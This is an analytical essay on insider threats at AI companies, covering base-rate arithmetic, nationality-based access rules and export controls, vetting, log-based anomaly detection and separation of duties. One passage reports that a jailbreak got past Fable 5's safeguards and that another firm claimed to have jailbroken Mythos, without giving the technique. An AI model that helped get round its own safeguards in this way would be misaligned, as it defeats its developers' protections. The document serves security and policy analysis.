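A rate also means little without a period of time. Herbig lists 67 people who began spying between 1990 and 2015, or about 2.6 a year. If nearly three million people had access, as in 2019, that is roughly one in 1.1 million each year, but about one in 38,000 over a thirty-year career.

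The definition of a spy makes almost as much difference. *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh 2021), an analysis for the libertarian Cato Institute, counts 1,485 identified spies on US soil between 1990 and 2019, about twenty times as many as Herbig's 67. Nowrasteh includes foreigners, people who stole from private organisations and people who broke arms-export laws, among them smugglers who sold weapons to drug cartels. Companies were the victims in 16.3% of cases, or about 240 over thirty years. These cases are the closest in his count to theft from an AI company, but they can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many employees had access to secrets worth stealing.

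The rate at an AI company could be much higher than these averages, because its secrets attract recruiters. Among Herbig's 67 recent offenders, 40% were recruits rather than volunteers, and a foreign intelligence service had approached 60% of those recruits, or about a quarter of the whole group. Major and Oleson (2017), in *Espionage Against America*, name trade secrets and research data as highly prized targets, and information technology as one of the industries spies most want to penetrate. Lang warns that states use LinkedIn and Facebook to find and entice employees who know about sensitive technology.

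Foreign services choose whom to approach, so the risk is not spread evenly across a company. Suppose that 50 of the 2,000 people can copy the model weights. If one of the two offenders is among those 50 because a foreign service sought her out, the base rate in that group is 2%, twenty times the company's average.

Intelligence services that recruit insiders can also make the check less accurate. A careful service would prefer an employee with no debts and no disciplinary record, because she is less likely to attract attention. If the check caught 20% of such recruits and still flagged 10% of harmless people, a flag would only double the odds that an employee was a recruit.

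The answer also depends on what counts as misuse. An engineer who keeps some old code when she changes jobs has misused her access, and this kind of misuse may be far more common than espionage. Perhaps fewer than 0.1% of the people who could sell a model to a foreign state do so. A company that treats the two as one category will either exaggerate the risk of catastrophe or overlook much ordinary theft.

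### If the rate is ten times higher

If the base rate is 1%, 20 of the 2,000 people would misuse their access. The same check then flags 16 offenders and 198 harmless people, so the chance that a flagged engineer is an offender rises from 0.8% to about 7.5%. The check catches ten times as many offenders, while the number of false alarms barely changes because nearly everyone is still harmless.

| Base rate | Offenders among 2,000 people | Offenders flagged | Harmless people flagged | Share of flagged people who are offenders |
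|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001%, Lang's estimate for spies | 0.02 | 0.016 | 200 | 0.008% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1.6 | 200 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 20 | 16 | 198 | 7.5% |
| 10% | 200 | 160 | 180 | 47% |

If only 7.5% of flags were correct, a flag would be a good reason to look more closely at someone but a poor reason to accuse her. Even at a base rate of 10%, which would alarm any employer, slightly more than half of the people flagged would be harmless.

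The value of turning down the applicant with a fivefold risk changes just as much. With a base rate of 1%, her risk is 5%, and choosing an average candidate for the $1 billion post instead is worth $40 million. At Lang's rate for spies, it is worth only $40,000, and a few weeks' delay in filling the post could easily cancel that out. A company that doesn't know its base rate therefore can't tell whether refusing her is worthwhile. It can be more confident about less sensitive posts. If nobody in the post could do more than $1 million of damage, avoiding her extra risk is worth only $40,000 even at a base rate of 1%, so the company would usually do better to hire the best engineer.

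## Is nationality a sound ground for refusing access?

A company that can't tell which engineer will misuse her access may be tempted to rely on immigration status, which it already knows because US law makes employers check that new staff may work in the country. In June 2026 the US government went further and made nationality the test for using two of Anthropic's models.

### Eighteen days in June

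On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, he told the company to obtain an individual licence before providing Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any other country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

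Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a probable reason for the directive. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards on Fable 5. It had reviewed a demonstration and thought the technique revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. CNA's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models, Axios reports* reports a claim that the department acted after another company said it had jailbroken Mythos. Neither account mentions misconduct by a foreign employee. If officials were worried about a jailbreak, nationality was an odd basis for restricting access, because an American could use the same technique.

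Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, including its own foreign staff, until the department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation. That decision resolved the issue only for those two models. Just Security also cites a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of US AI companies from the most advanced models, but left the idea out of a June executive order after the industry objected.

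Later measures restricted organisations rather than individuals of particular nationalities. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations that federal officials had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 19 November the Commerce Department published a rule on foreign companies that rent advanced chips in distant data centres. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that the rule depends on where the customer or its parent company has its headquarters. It could therefore affect an American engineer at a Chinese company but not a Chinese engineer at an American one. The department is taking comments until 18 January 2027. No general ban on foreign staff at AI companies seems to have followed by the start of December 2026.

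### How an answer on a screen can be an export

Lutnick's letter covered "deemed exports". Under the Export Administration Regulations, which govern civilian technology with military uses, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Showing it on a screen or explaining it aloud counts as a release. Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have worked under this rule for decades.

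In these regulations, "foreign person" excludes permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer charged with bugging OpenAI, had been a permanent resident since 2020, so the deemed-export rule would not have applied to him. The rule classifies the people it does cover by their most recent citizenship or permanent residence. A researcher who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, even if her parents still live in Wuhan.

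Companies manage deemed exports with a written technology control plan, which the Commerce Department expects to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. Most firms can meet the information-security part by recording who opened which file. Just Security argues that an AI company needs to record employees' prompts to its internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file.

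Suppose a Chinese citizen on a work visa joins a team that tests an unreleased model. The company first works out whether the model's answers might contain controlled technology. They hardly ever will if she measures how well it summarises contracts, so she needs no licence for that work. But if she tests whether the model can help someone make a chemical weapon, showing her one answer might be enough to break the law.

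For technology under the civilian regulations, the company can apply for a licence. Each application covers one person and includes her résumé, which officials read for signs that she might pass the technology on. She must stay away from the controlled work until they decide, and they can attach conditions to the licence. A colleague from an allied country might not need a licence, because exceptions cover some technology for nationals of partner countries. No comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

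Some answers might instead count as military technical data under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), where the policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Companies can't always know in advance which kind of answer a model will give, so Just Security expects them to keep some employees out of certain weapons tests while letting those employees use the model for other work.

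Lutnick's letter was much broader because it controlled the models themselves. The same researcher would have needed a licence even to ask Fable 5 to tidy up a spreadsheet. She might also have needed one without opening Fable 5 herself. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a deemed export can occur when a company's internal tools automatically send a foreign employee's requests to a controlled model.

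### The case for counting nationality

In January 2026, eleven senators, including Tom Cotton, Mike Lee and James Risch, asked the Energy Department to ban Chinese citizens from its national laboratories. According to The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*, they argued that Chinese law requires citizens to support the country's intelligence services and that Beijing intimidates people abroad. They also doubted that the department could properly vet so many people. About 3,200 Chinese nationals received permission to work at the laboratories in the 2024 fiscal year.

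This argument doesn't depend on thinking badly of Chinese scientists. An honest scientist may have a mother in Chengdu whom the police could threaten. Investigators looking into the scientist's past would find nothing wrong, because the danger comes from what a government might do to the scientist's family later.

Governments also recruit with rewards. In *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a report for the think tank ITIF, Tromblay (2025) calls insiders the most damaging route for Chinese economic espionage. He points to the Thousand Talents programme, which recruited researchers from abroad, and to newer "foreign expert" schemes.

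Several Trump administration officials consider AI companies' employment of Chinese nationals a security vulnerability, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, has raised similar concerns about foreign nationals in general. She told Fox News Digital, in remarks that Mint reported, that just learning what a company is working on and with whom is useful to a spy, even without stealing a whole model.

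Statistics also give some support for refusing access by nationality. In Nowrasteh's count of identified spies, about 60% were born abroad. He put the yearly chance of being an identified spy at 1 in 2.2 million for foreign-born residents and 1 in 13.1 million for native-born Americans. The groups do differ in this count, but the sixfold ratio probably overstates the difference among people with similar jobs, because it compares whole populations and immigrants are more likely than other Americans to work in technology. The count also includes arms smugglers, and investigators may look harder at immigrants.

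### What a passport leaves out

A company of 2,000 people, half of them foreign-born, might have two future offenders. If the sixfold figure is correct, on average 1.7 of the two would be foreign-born. Excluding all 1,000 foreign-born employees would remove most of the expected offenders, but the company would also lose about 998 people who would have done nothing wrong, and few companies could replace half their staff at any price.

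Even the two expected offenders might be replaced, because a foreign intelligence service that could no longer reach a company through foreign staff would have more reason to approach Americans, and it would find some willing. Aldrich Ames, John Walker and Ana Montes were all US citizens. In 2022 a jury found Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen who had worked at Twitter, guilty of acting for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had sold private information about critics of the kingdom for hundreds of thousands of dollars. Splice Today's *America's AI Boom Comes With a National Security Question* (2026) discusses the risk of Chinese spying on technology companies, but its opening example is Eileen Wang, a former mayor of a Los Angeles suburb who agreed to plead guilty to acting as an illegal agent of China.

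The legal duty that the senators cite also applies equally to every Chinese citizen, so it can't help a company tell which of them Beijing will approach or who would comply. The pressure they describe depends more on family than on citizenship. An engineer whose mother lives in Chengdu can still be pressured through her after becoming an American citizen. Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026) reported in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* that Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" in April and proposed a faster path to citizenship for them. Faster citizenship could help companies keep their researchers and avoid licences, but it would not reduce the risk of coercion.

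AI companies do not publish figures on their employees' nationality, so outsiders cannot say exactly how many people a ban would exclude. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, estimate that up to 70% of technical staff at leading AI companies are foreign-born. Many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, so the paper's conclusion that a ban on foreign nationals would lock out most of these companies' engineers is too strong. Just Security cites a similar figure, roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023, but that figure also counts people who only studied abroad.

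Even so, the loss could be large, and China would probably gain from it. Just Security cites a count by the think tank MacroPolo, which found that 38% of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. These researchers increasingly have good jobs at home. An Economist tally, reported by Marine Corps Times, found that about 30% of NeurIPS authors educated in China were still there in 2019, compared with 68% in 2025. Just Security also reports that 72% of China-educated AI researchers work at US institutions, but the 68% and 72% figures can't both describe the same group.

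Most Chinese researchers who have already moved to the US stay there. Of about 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at US institutions in 2019, 87% were still in the country in 2025, according to Carnegie Endowment figures in the same article. This is evidence against the idea that these researchers generally come to learn and then leave, though staying doesn't prove that someone has kept every secret. The Quincy Institute's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* calls exclusion by nationality strategic self-harm and recommends tighter controls only in clearly defined sensitive fields. Dismissing a researcher can also harm an AI company, because she takes her knowledge of its methods with her and now has a reason to use it elsewhere.

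### The record of the China Initiative

The Justice Department ran the China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022 to prosecute trade-secret theft and other spying for China. Marine Corps Times counts 77 cases. In about 30% of them, prosecutors accused academics of failing to disclose Chinese partners or funding. In many of these, the rules had not required disclosure, or the alleged partner or money did not exist. The article says prosecutors charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and then dropped nearly all the charges.

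It also says that a jury convicted only one professor, the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who had lied to Pentagon investigators about joining a Chinese talent programme. That count seems to leave out a chemist in Kansas, whose convictions judges later overturned, and a mathematician in Illinois, whom a jury convicted of tax offences. No jury convicted any of the three of passing secrets to China. Lieber is American by birth, so a rule based on nationality would not have excluded him.

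These results don't rule out that China was stealing technology. Most of the 77 cases did not concern academics' disclosures, and in one of those a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aircraft-engine designs. The academic cases are also an imperfect guide to AI companies, because university scientists publish much of their work, while an engineer at OpenAI or Google may know things that a competitor would pay for. A company may also reasonably refuse access on weaker evidence than a prosecutor needs to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

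The cases do show how easily investigators can misread a connection with China. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities told Marine Corps Times that investigators treated co-authors as if they had worked together directly, and old ties as if they were current. A lower standard of proof would not have prevented these mistakes. A security officer who mistakenly believes that an applicant has a secret Chinese sponsor will turn her away, and she has no trial at which to show that the sponsor never existed.

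Software may repeat such errors on a larger scale. The Pentagon plans to automate its screening of the academics it funds, after its inspector general found that it lacked the staff to check more than 27,000 research awards. A House committee had already used AI tools for a report on research ties with China. The report named a state-backed laboratory in Wuhan as the sponsor of nine essays when it had supported only one. David Cattler, a former head of the agency that investigates people for security clearances, defends automated screening as a way to sort large amounts of data, as long as human analysts judge what a connection means.

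### Screening contacts instead of passports

Just Security proposes a compromise based on section 126.18 of ITAR. This rule lets foreign companies that receive American military technology share it with certain employees from third countries without a separate licence for each. Nationality alone does not bar anyone, but the company must either rely on a clearance from its own government or screen employees for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries. An employee with such contacts with people from the most restricted countries, including China, is presumed to pose a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise.

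| Employee with access to model weights | A passport rule | A review of contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen who left at eight and has no ties there | Refuses her | Probably clears her |
| Chinese citizen who phones and visits her parents in Wuhan | Refuses her | Probably flags her |
| Naturalised American with the same parents and visits | Clears her | Flags her only if the company reviews citizens |
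| American-born scientist with hidden pay from a Chinese university | Clears him | May flag him, if the company reviews citizens |
| American with no foreign ties who wants to sell secrets | Clears him | Clears him |

Reviewing contacts is clearly better for the child emigrant, and it gives a company some chance of catching someone like Lieber. But it makes little difference to the woman with parents in Wuhan. Most people who grew up in China have relatives and friends there, and the rule's test of continuing contact with a country's nationals could cover a phone call home. If a company counts every such contact, it will flag most of its Chinese staff and few others. That is close to a nationality rule, and it takes more paperwork. If the company reviews only foreign nationals, it will also miss the two Americans with ties to China.

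To judge risk rather than origin, a company would have to review everyone who has the same access, including citizens, and distinguish between kinds of foreign contact. Someone who takes an undisclosed salary from a foreign university has chosen to take the money and hide it, which can justify refusing access in much the same way as a lie on a disclosure form. Having parents abroad involves no such choice or concealment, but it is a reason to ask whether anyone has approached the person or her family, and to make sure that she could not copy the weights alone if somebody did.

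Judging such contacts takes knowledge that most employers lack. A payment from a university in Shenzhen might be a fee for one lecture or the first instalment from a talent programme. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. Former intelligence officers may be better at telling these cases apart, but without current government intelligence they too will sometimes have to guess.

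The woman with parents in Wuhan may be the only person at the company who would know that a foreign intelligence service had become interested in it. If the police visit her parents and ask about her work, she is much more likely to report it when the company has told her beforehand that she won't lose her job for doing so.

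## Can watching people after hiring catch what vetting misses?

Vetting covers only what someone did before being hired. Most known spies turned against their employers years after they joined, so employers also look for signs of trouble among people who already have access. They recheck public records, run software that looks for unusual activity on company computers, and ask staff to report colleagues who worry them.

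### The critical path

*Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) gives the best-known account of how a trusted employee becomes a danger, in four steps. First, the employee brings a predisposition to the job, such as a drinking problem, a history of breaking rules or ties to a hostile group. Then something puts her under stress, such as a death in the family, a debt or a bad performance review. She starts to behave in ways that worry people, such as picking fights or ignoring security rules. Finally, her managers respond badly, perhaps by doing nothing or by dismissing her so harshly that she wants revenge.

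The U.S. Secret Service and CERT Coordination Center's *Insider Threat Study* describes a case that includes most of these steps. (CERT is a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University.) A system administrator at a defence manufacturer had built the company's network alone and grew angry when his role shrank. He moved the software that supported the factory onto a single server, then intimidated a colleague into handing over the only backup tapes. After the company fired him for abusing his coworkers, a hidden program he had planted deleted the last copy of the software.

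Shaw and Sellers built their model from studies of people who had already done harm, and from investigators' reports on spies such as Aldrich Ames. The Software Engineering Institute (2006) had earlier looked for factors common to sabotage and espionage. Shaw and Sellers considered more kinds of harm, applying their four steps to Benedict Arnold's treachery in 1780, Chelsea Manning's leak to WikiLeaks in 2010 and a mass shooting at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013.

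A model that fits such different cases may also fit many people who never harm anyone. Shaw and Sellers cite a finding that 92% of insiders had a negative experience at work before they gave secrets to a foreign government. But a stressful work environment counts as a negative experience, and they don't say how many loyal colleagues had one. They also list childhood summers with her family in Puerto Rico, a US territory, among the risk signs for Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba.

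The details also vary from one set of cases to another. In one study that Shaw and Sellers cite, 20 of 24 convicted spies had problems with alcohol. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) examined 83 people convicted of taking material from the US Department of Defense and found signs of an alcohol problem in only 12. Twenty of the 83 had suffered a setback at work that contributed to their decision. The project relied on public sources, which often leave such things out, so its counts are probably too low. Even so, the difference is too large to treat either figure as true of insiders in general.

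Few researchers have compared offenders with anyone else. In *Malicious Insiders*, Liang and Biros (2016) compared 30 people convicted in US courts of espionage and similar offences with 30 founders of Fortune 500 companies, reasoning that founders would not attack their own firms. They used software to search press reports, court papers and biographies for words that matched the symptoms of mental disorders. This method classified 14 of the offenders and three of the founders as having antisocial personality disorder. Job dissatisfaction did not distinguish the groups, since 50 of the 60 people had expressed it.

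This comparison is weak. Founders differ from ordinary employees in many ways, and reporters describe a convicted spy less kindly than a successful businessman. One symptom of antisocial personality disorder is a failure to obey the law, which people convicted of crimes show almost by definition.

In a pilot study by the model's developers, employees regarded as sound averaged 14.8 points on a risk score based on the model, people referred for investigation averaged 27.0, and known offenders averaged 51.7. The model predicts this order, but investigators compile thick files on known offenders, which give a scorer more problems to find. A better test would score employees first and then wait to see who offends, but serious offences are so rare that it would need an enormous number of employees.

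Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening to Prevent Insider Attacks*, call the model descriptive rather than predictive. They reviewed research and interviewed nine experts to decide whether the Department of Defense should screen every applicant for the predispositions in the model, and concluded that this would be premature. They preferred to screen people in the most sensitive posts and employees someone had raised a concern about.

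*Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* (Shaw, 2024) describes several further additions to the model, including stress from mergers and pandemics, immaturity, and the possibility that suicidal thoughts are a gateway to insider acts. Each addition helps the model explain more past cases but also makes it fit more harmless people. Shaw's team has turned the model into scoring tools, one of which takes about 20 minutes per person. These may help a security team organise what it knows about someone it is already worried about, but on the published evidence they are a poor basis for ranking a whole workforce.

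### Automatic record checks

The US government used to reinvestigate people with security clearances every five or ten years, depending on the level. Some convicted spies said they had seen the gap between reviews as an opportunity. Under a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0, which began in 2018, agencies are replacing these reviews with continuous vetting. Computers regularly check public records and criminal, terrorism and financial databases for new entries about each person.

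Suppose the police arrest a cleared engineer for drunk driving. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency receives an alert and confirms that the record is hers and serious enough to pursue. Investigators then gather the facts, and an adjudicator applies the same guidelines used at hiring. The agency may help her deal with the problem, or suspend or revoke her clearance.

By October 2021 the Department of Defense had enrolled about 3.6 million people in an early version of the system. Officials can now learn of an arrest within days, when they might once have waited years. That is an improvement, but learning of arrests sooner doesn't necessarily prevent espionage, and the government has published little that would show how often the system prevents it.

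The cases collected by Jaros and colleagues suggest that checking police and credit records after hiring would miss many offenders. Only 25 of the 83 offenders showed signs of criminal conduct that would have counted against them under the clearance guidelines, and only 21 showed signs of financial trouble. At least 37 therefore showed neither, as far as public sources reveal. Nearly all had broken rules on handling protected information, but Jaros and colleagues note that by then they had probably already committed the crime. Police and credit databases would not have recorded those violations.

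### How software decides that a day is unusual

An employer's own computers hold more relevant evidence in their logs, which record who signed in, which files people opened and what they copied or printed. User behaviour analytics software uses several weeks of these logs to learn a baseline of what is normal for each person and for others in similar jobs. It then scores each person's daily activity by how far it departs from that baseline and sends the highest scores to an analyst.

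An engineer might download about 200 megabytes a day, with a typical variation of 50 either way. If she downloads 600 one day, that is eight times the typical variation above her average. Real products combine many such measurements. Some train a neural network to predict normal activity and treat the days it predicts badly as suspicious.

The score shows that the employee's activity on Tuesday was unusual, but not why. The analyst has to find out which files she took, whether she needed them and whether her manager knew. She may have moved to another team that morning.

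Software that looks for unusual behaviour should do better against sabotage than against fraud, or against an AI company's tester who misuses the model she works on. *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and colleagues, 2006) analysed 116 cases from American critical infrastructure. Most saboteurs attacked remotely and outside normal hours, often through an account that was not their own, whereas most fraudsters worked in the office during the day, under their own names, using commands their jobs required.

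### How many alerts would one company get?

Axelsson (2000) explained in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* why so many alerts are false. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intruders. A detector that catches 70% of the intruders' records flags 14. If it also flags one harmless record in 1,000, it raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only 1.4% of its alarms are real. Even if it flags only one in 100,000, 58% of its alarms are real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such systems more than missed attacks do.

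Bayes' rule applies again to the company of 2,000 people. If its software scores each person once on each of 250 working days, it produces 500,000 scores a year. Suppose two insiders each misuse their access on ten of those days, and the software flags 80% of these 20 days. It then raises 16 correct alerts. The number of false alerts depends on how often it flags a harmless day.

| Share of harmless days flagged | False alerts per working day | False alerts per year | Share of alerts that are correct |
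|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 25,000 | 0.06% |
| 1% | 20 | 5,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 500 | 3% |
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 50 | 24% |

The lower rows are too optimistic, because fewer false alerts usually mean more misses, as with the polygraph. At a false-alert rate of 1%, the company gets 20 false alerts a day. If each takes half an hour to check, checking them is more than a full-time job for one analyst. If false alerts fell at random, the software would flag 92% of harmless employees at least once in a year, so a company that kept a permanent note of every alert would soon have one on almost everybody.

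Monitoring still has an advantage over a single test at hiring, because an insider who misuses her access on ten days gives the software ten chances to detect it. An analyst can also check each alert before anyone acts on it, because the alert concerns something that has already happened.

### Why good test scores may not carry over

Companies rarely let researchers publish results on their employees' logs, so most researchers test detectors on artificial data distributed by CERT. Glasser and Lindauer (2013) described in *Bridging the Gap* how they generated it. One popular version simulates 1,000 employees over about 17 months, 70 of whom turn malicious. Only about 7,300 of its 32.8 million recorded actions are malicious, so accuracy is a very poor measure of a detector on these data, since a program that called every action harmless would be 99.98% accurate.

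Rankings are more informative. In *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams*, Tuor and colleagues (2017) tested neural networks on a version of the dataset with 4,000 employees. On average, their best network scored malicious activity as more anomalous than about 95.5% of all activity. That would save analysts a great deal of reading, but if 4,000 people each received a daily score, about 180 would still rank above an insider at that level.

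Newer detectors use language models, which can read log entries as text and explain why a sequence looks suspicious. *RedChronos* (2025) reports that one such system matched or beat earlier methods on two versions of the CERT data, and that it cut manual log review at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu by about 90%. The second result is more interesting because it comes from a real workplace, but it doesn't show how many real insiders the system caught or missed.

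CERT's simulated offenders follow a few scripts. In one, an employee who has never worked late starts signing in at night, copies files to a removable drive, uploads them to WikiLeaks and soon leaves the company. A detector trained on some examples of a script and tested on others can learn the script itself, but real offenders don't share one. Their harmless colleagues also behave less predictably than simulated ones. They change projects, cover for each other and work all night before a deadline, and an AI engineer may leave software agents running overnight under her own account. In the popular version of the data, 7% of employees are malicious, far more than any company should expect.

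### What colleagues notice

People who work with an insider may notice things that logs don't contain. Jaros and colleagues studied 83 offenders, 21 of whom had discussed their activities with someone who was neither an accomplice nor a foreign contact, usually a friend or colleague. In 32 cases, somebody noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

In 51 of these cases, nobody is known to have noticed anything. Somebody did notice in 32, and the behaviour was reported in 23 of those. Jaros and colleagues found no evidence of a report in the other nine. Security officers often complain that colleagues see the signs and say nothing, but on these figures, failing to notice was the larger problem. Some people probably did notice, but didn't want to admit after an arrest that they had kept quiet.

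Shaw and Sellers cite a study of attacks on financial companies in which, in 31% of cases, other people knew specific details of the insider's plans. Coworkers were among those who knew in about two thirds of these cases, or roughly a fifth of all the attacks. Shaw and Sellers say that some coworkers stay silent because they fear ruining a colleague's career, some because they fear revenge, and some because they think management favours the person and will ignore a warning.

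Supervisors may also keep a problem to themselves. Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents in an online chat group until his arrest in April 2023. The Air Force inspector general found that several people in his unit knew of up to four incidents in which he looked at or took notes on intelligence he did not need. Some deliberately withheld the full details from security officials, partly because they feared an overreaction. The inspector general thought a proper report could have stopped the leaks several months earlier. Continuous vetting would have helped little, because taking notes at work doesn't appear in police or bank records.

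A company can make reporting easier by naming a few specific acts to report, such as asking for a colleague's password or taking restricted files home. "Report suspicious behaviour" is a poor instruction, because staff may apply it to anyone who is foreign, shy or unhappy. Employees also need to know what happens to a colleague they report.

Logs and colleagues work best together. In the sabotage cases that Cappelli and colleagues analysed, people usually noticed the damage first, often because a system had failed, and investigators then used logs to identify the culprit. Many of the people who noticed did not work in security, and in almost a quarter of the cases they included customers. At OpenAI, staff likewise found the recorder before cameras pointed to a suspect. Most of the saboteurs had tried to hide their actions, some by altering the logs, so logs need protection from the people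 whose activity they record.

### Monitoring can create the problem it looks for

Employees may resent being watched. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples in *The Impact of Electronic Monitoring on Employees' Job Satisfaction, Stress, Performance, and Counterproductive Work Behavior*. Monitored employees were slightly more stressed and slightly less satisfied, and they performed no better. They also broke rules slightly more often (a correlation of 0.09), though some companies may have started monitoring because their staff were already breaking rules.

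An experiment in *Stripped of Agency* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2023) avoids that difficulty. The researchers gave about 200 American employees a set of tasks and an opportunity to cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. That half cheated more. Thiel and colleagues think monitoring makes people feel less responsible for their own conduct because someone else is policing it. Cheating on a small task is very different from stealing a model, and someone planning a serious theft might be more afraid of surveillance. But the result is a good reason to concentrate monitoring on the weight store and other critical systems, rather than track everyone's typing speed and lunch breaks.

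Fair treatment seems to reduce the harm. *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990) describes a natural experiment in which a manufacturer temporarily cut pay by 15% at two plants. Theft rose at both, but much less at the plant where managers explained the cut fully and showed regret. The pay cut was the same at both plants, so the difference probably came from how the company treated the workers.

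Managers have the most to gain from treating people courteously when they discipline or dismiss them. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for spying on executives' messages and attacked the company's computers several years later. He said security staff had humiliated him when they removed him. Offenders have good reason to blame someone else, but the company would have lost nothing by treating him courteously. Jaros and colleagues recommend training managers to calm such conflicts and making sure that dismissed employees keep no access, which works even if the training fails.

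There is less evidence that help with debt prevents insider acts. Money was the most common motive in the cases Jaros and colleagues studied, but they attribute it mostly to greed. Most of the fraudsters Cappelli and colleagues studied showed no financial need. A hardship loan might keep a few desperate people from offending, and is worth offering for their own sake, but it probably would not have stopped most known offenders. Counselling also has limits, since Shaw reports many cases in which therapy did not prevent an insider act.

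### Protecting people who report wrongdoing

An engineer who believes her company is hiding a danger may look like a thief to the software, because she gathers documents outside her normal work, contacts people outside the company and may well be angry. Jaros and colleagues include Thomas Drake, a former National Security Agency official, among their 83 perpetrators, and describe him as leaking classified information because he opposed domestic spying. Drake had first complained through official channels. In 2011 prosecutors dropped all ten felony charges against him in return for a guilty plea to a misdemeanour. A model trained on such cases may learn to flag whistleblowers.

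Employers can also deliberately use monitoring against whistleblowers. The US Food and Drug Administration, looking for leaks of confidential business information, secretly monitored the computers of five scientists who had complained that the agency was approving unsafe medical devices. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the software also captured their messages to members of Congress, lawyers and journalists. That year the Office of Special Counsel, which handles complaints from federal whistleblowers, urged agencies to make sure that monitoring did not interfere with protected disclosures.

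In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies for an anonymous way to raise safety concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, later met part of this request by requiring large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. It also forbids retaliation against staff responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger.

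Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies describe their defences against insiders to regulators in a confidential annex, because a public description could help a malicious employee. That is sensible for alert thresholds and the layout of the monitoring system. But the company should tell staff what kinds of data it collects, who can see them and what happens after an alert. It should also exclude the anonymous channel and messages to regulators from routine monitoring. If an alert is about an employee who recently raised a safety concern, someone outside the security team and that employee's management should decide whether to investigate.

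## How can work be arranged so that no one acts alone?

Vetting and monitoring both depend on somebody noticing an employee who poses a threat in time. A company can also arrange its work so that an employee nobody has noticed can't do much damage alone. Banks and nuclear forces have done this for decades by limiting each person's access, dividing sensitive jobs between people, and requiring a colleague's approval for dangerous actions.

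### What banks and nuclear crews do

Least privilege means giving each person only the access that their current task needs. Computer scientists at MIT were recommending it by 1975, mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors. They compared it to the military rule that people may see a secret only if they need to know it. A bank applies it by letting a cashier pay out a few thousand pounds but not move money between branches. The US Air Force applies it by allowing only as many people to work on a nuclear weapon as the operation requires.

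Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive process so that no one person can complete it. When a bank buys computers, one employee places the order, a second confirms that they arrived, and a third pays the bill. An employee would then need two accomplices to make the bank pay for computers that don't exist. In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, argued that computer security had neglected this kind of rule. Researchers had concentrated on military systems, which mainly had to stop people from reading secrets, whereas a business mainly needs to stop people from falsifying its records.

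A fixed division of jobs is awkward for a small team. Nash and Poland discuss a more flexible version, dynamic separation of duty. For example, any clerk could enter or approve payments, but no clerk could approve a payment they had entered. Nash and Poland also found that a widely used product for protecting financial transactions separated duties sensibly without meeting Clark and Wilson's formal rules.

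In nuclear weapons work, Sigma 14 access covers information about how someone might bypass a weapon's safeguards against unauthorised use. The Department of Defense bars people who hold it from any two-person team that could give them access to a weapon. An AI company could similarly bar the people who design the alarms on its model weight store from opening the store.

Multi-party authorisation requires two or more people to approve an action before a system carries it out. A safe-deposit box that opens only with both the customer's key and the bank's is a simple mechanical version. According to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, American missile crews have to turn two keys within a short time of each other, and the keys are too far apart for one person to turn both.

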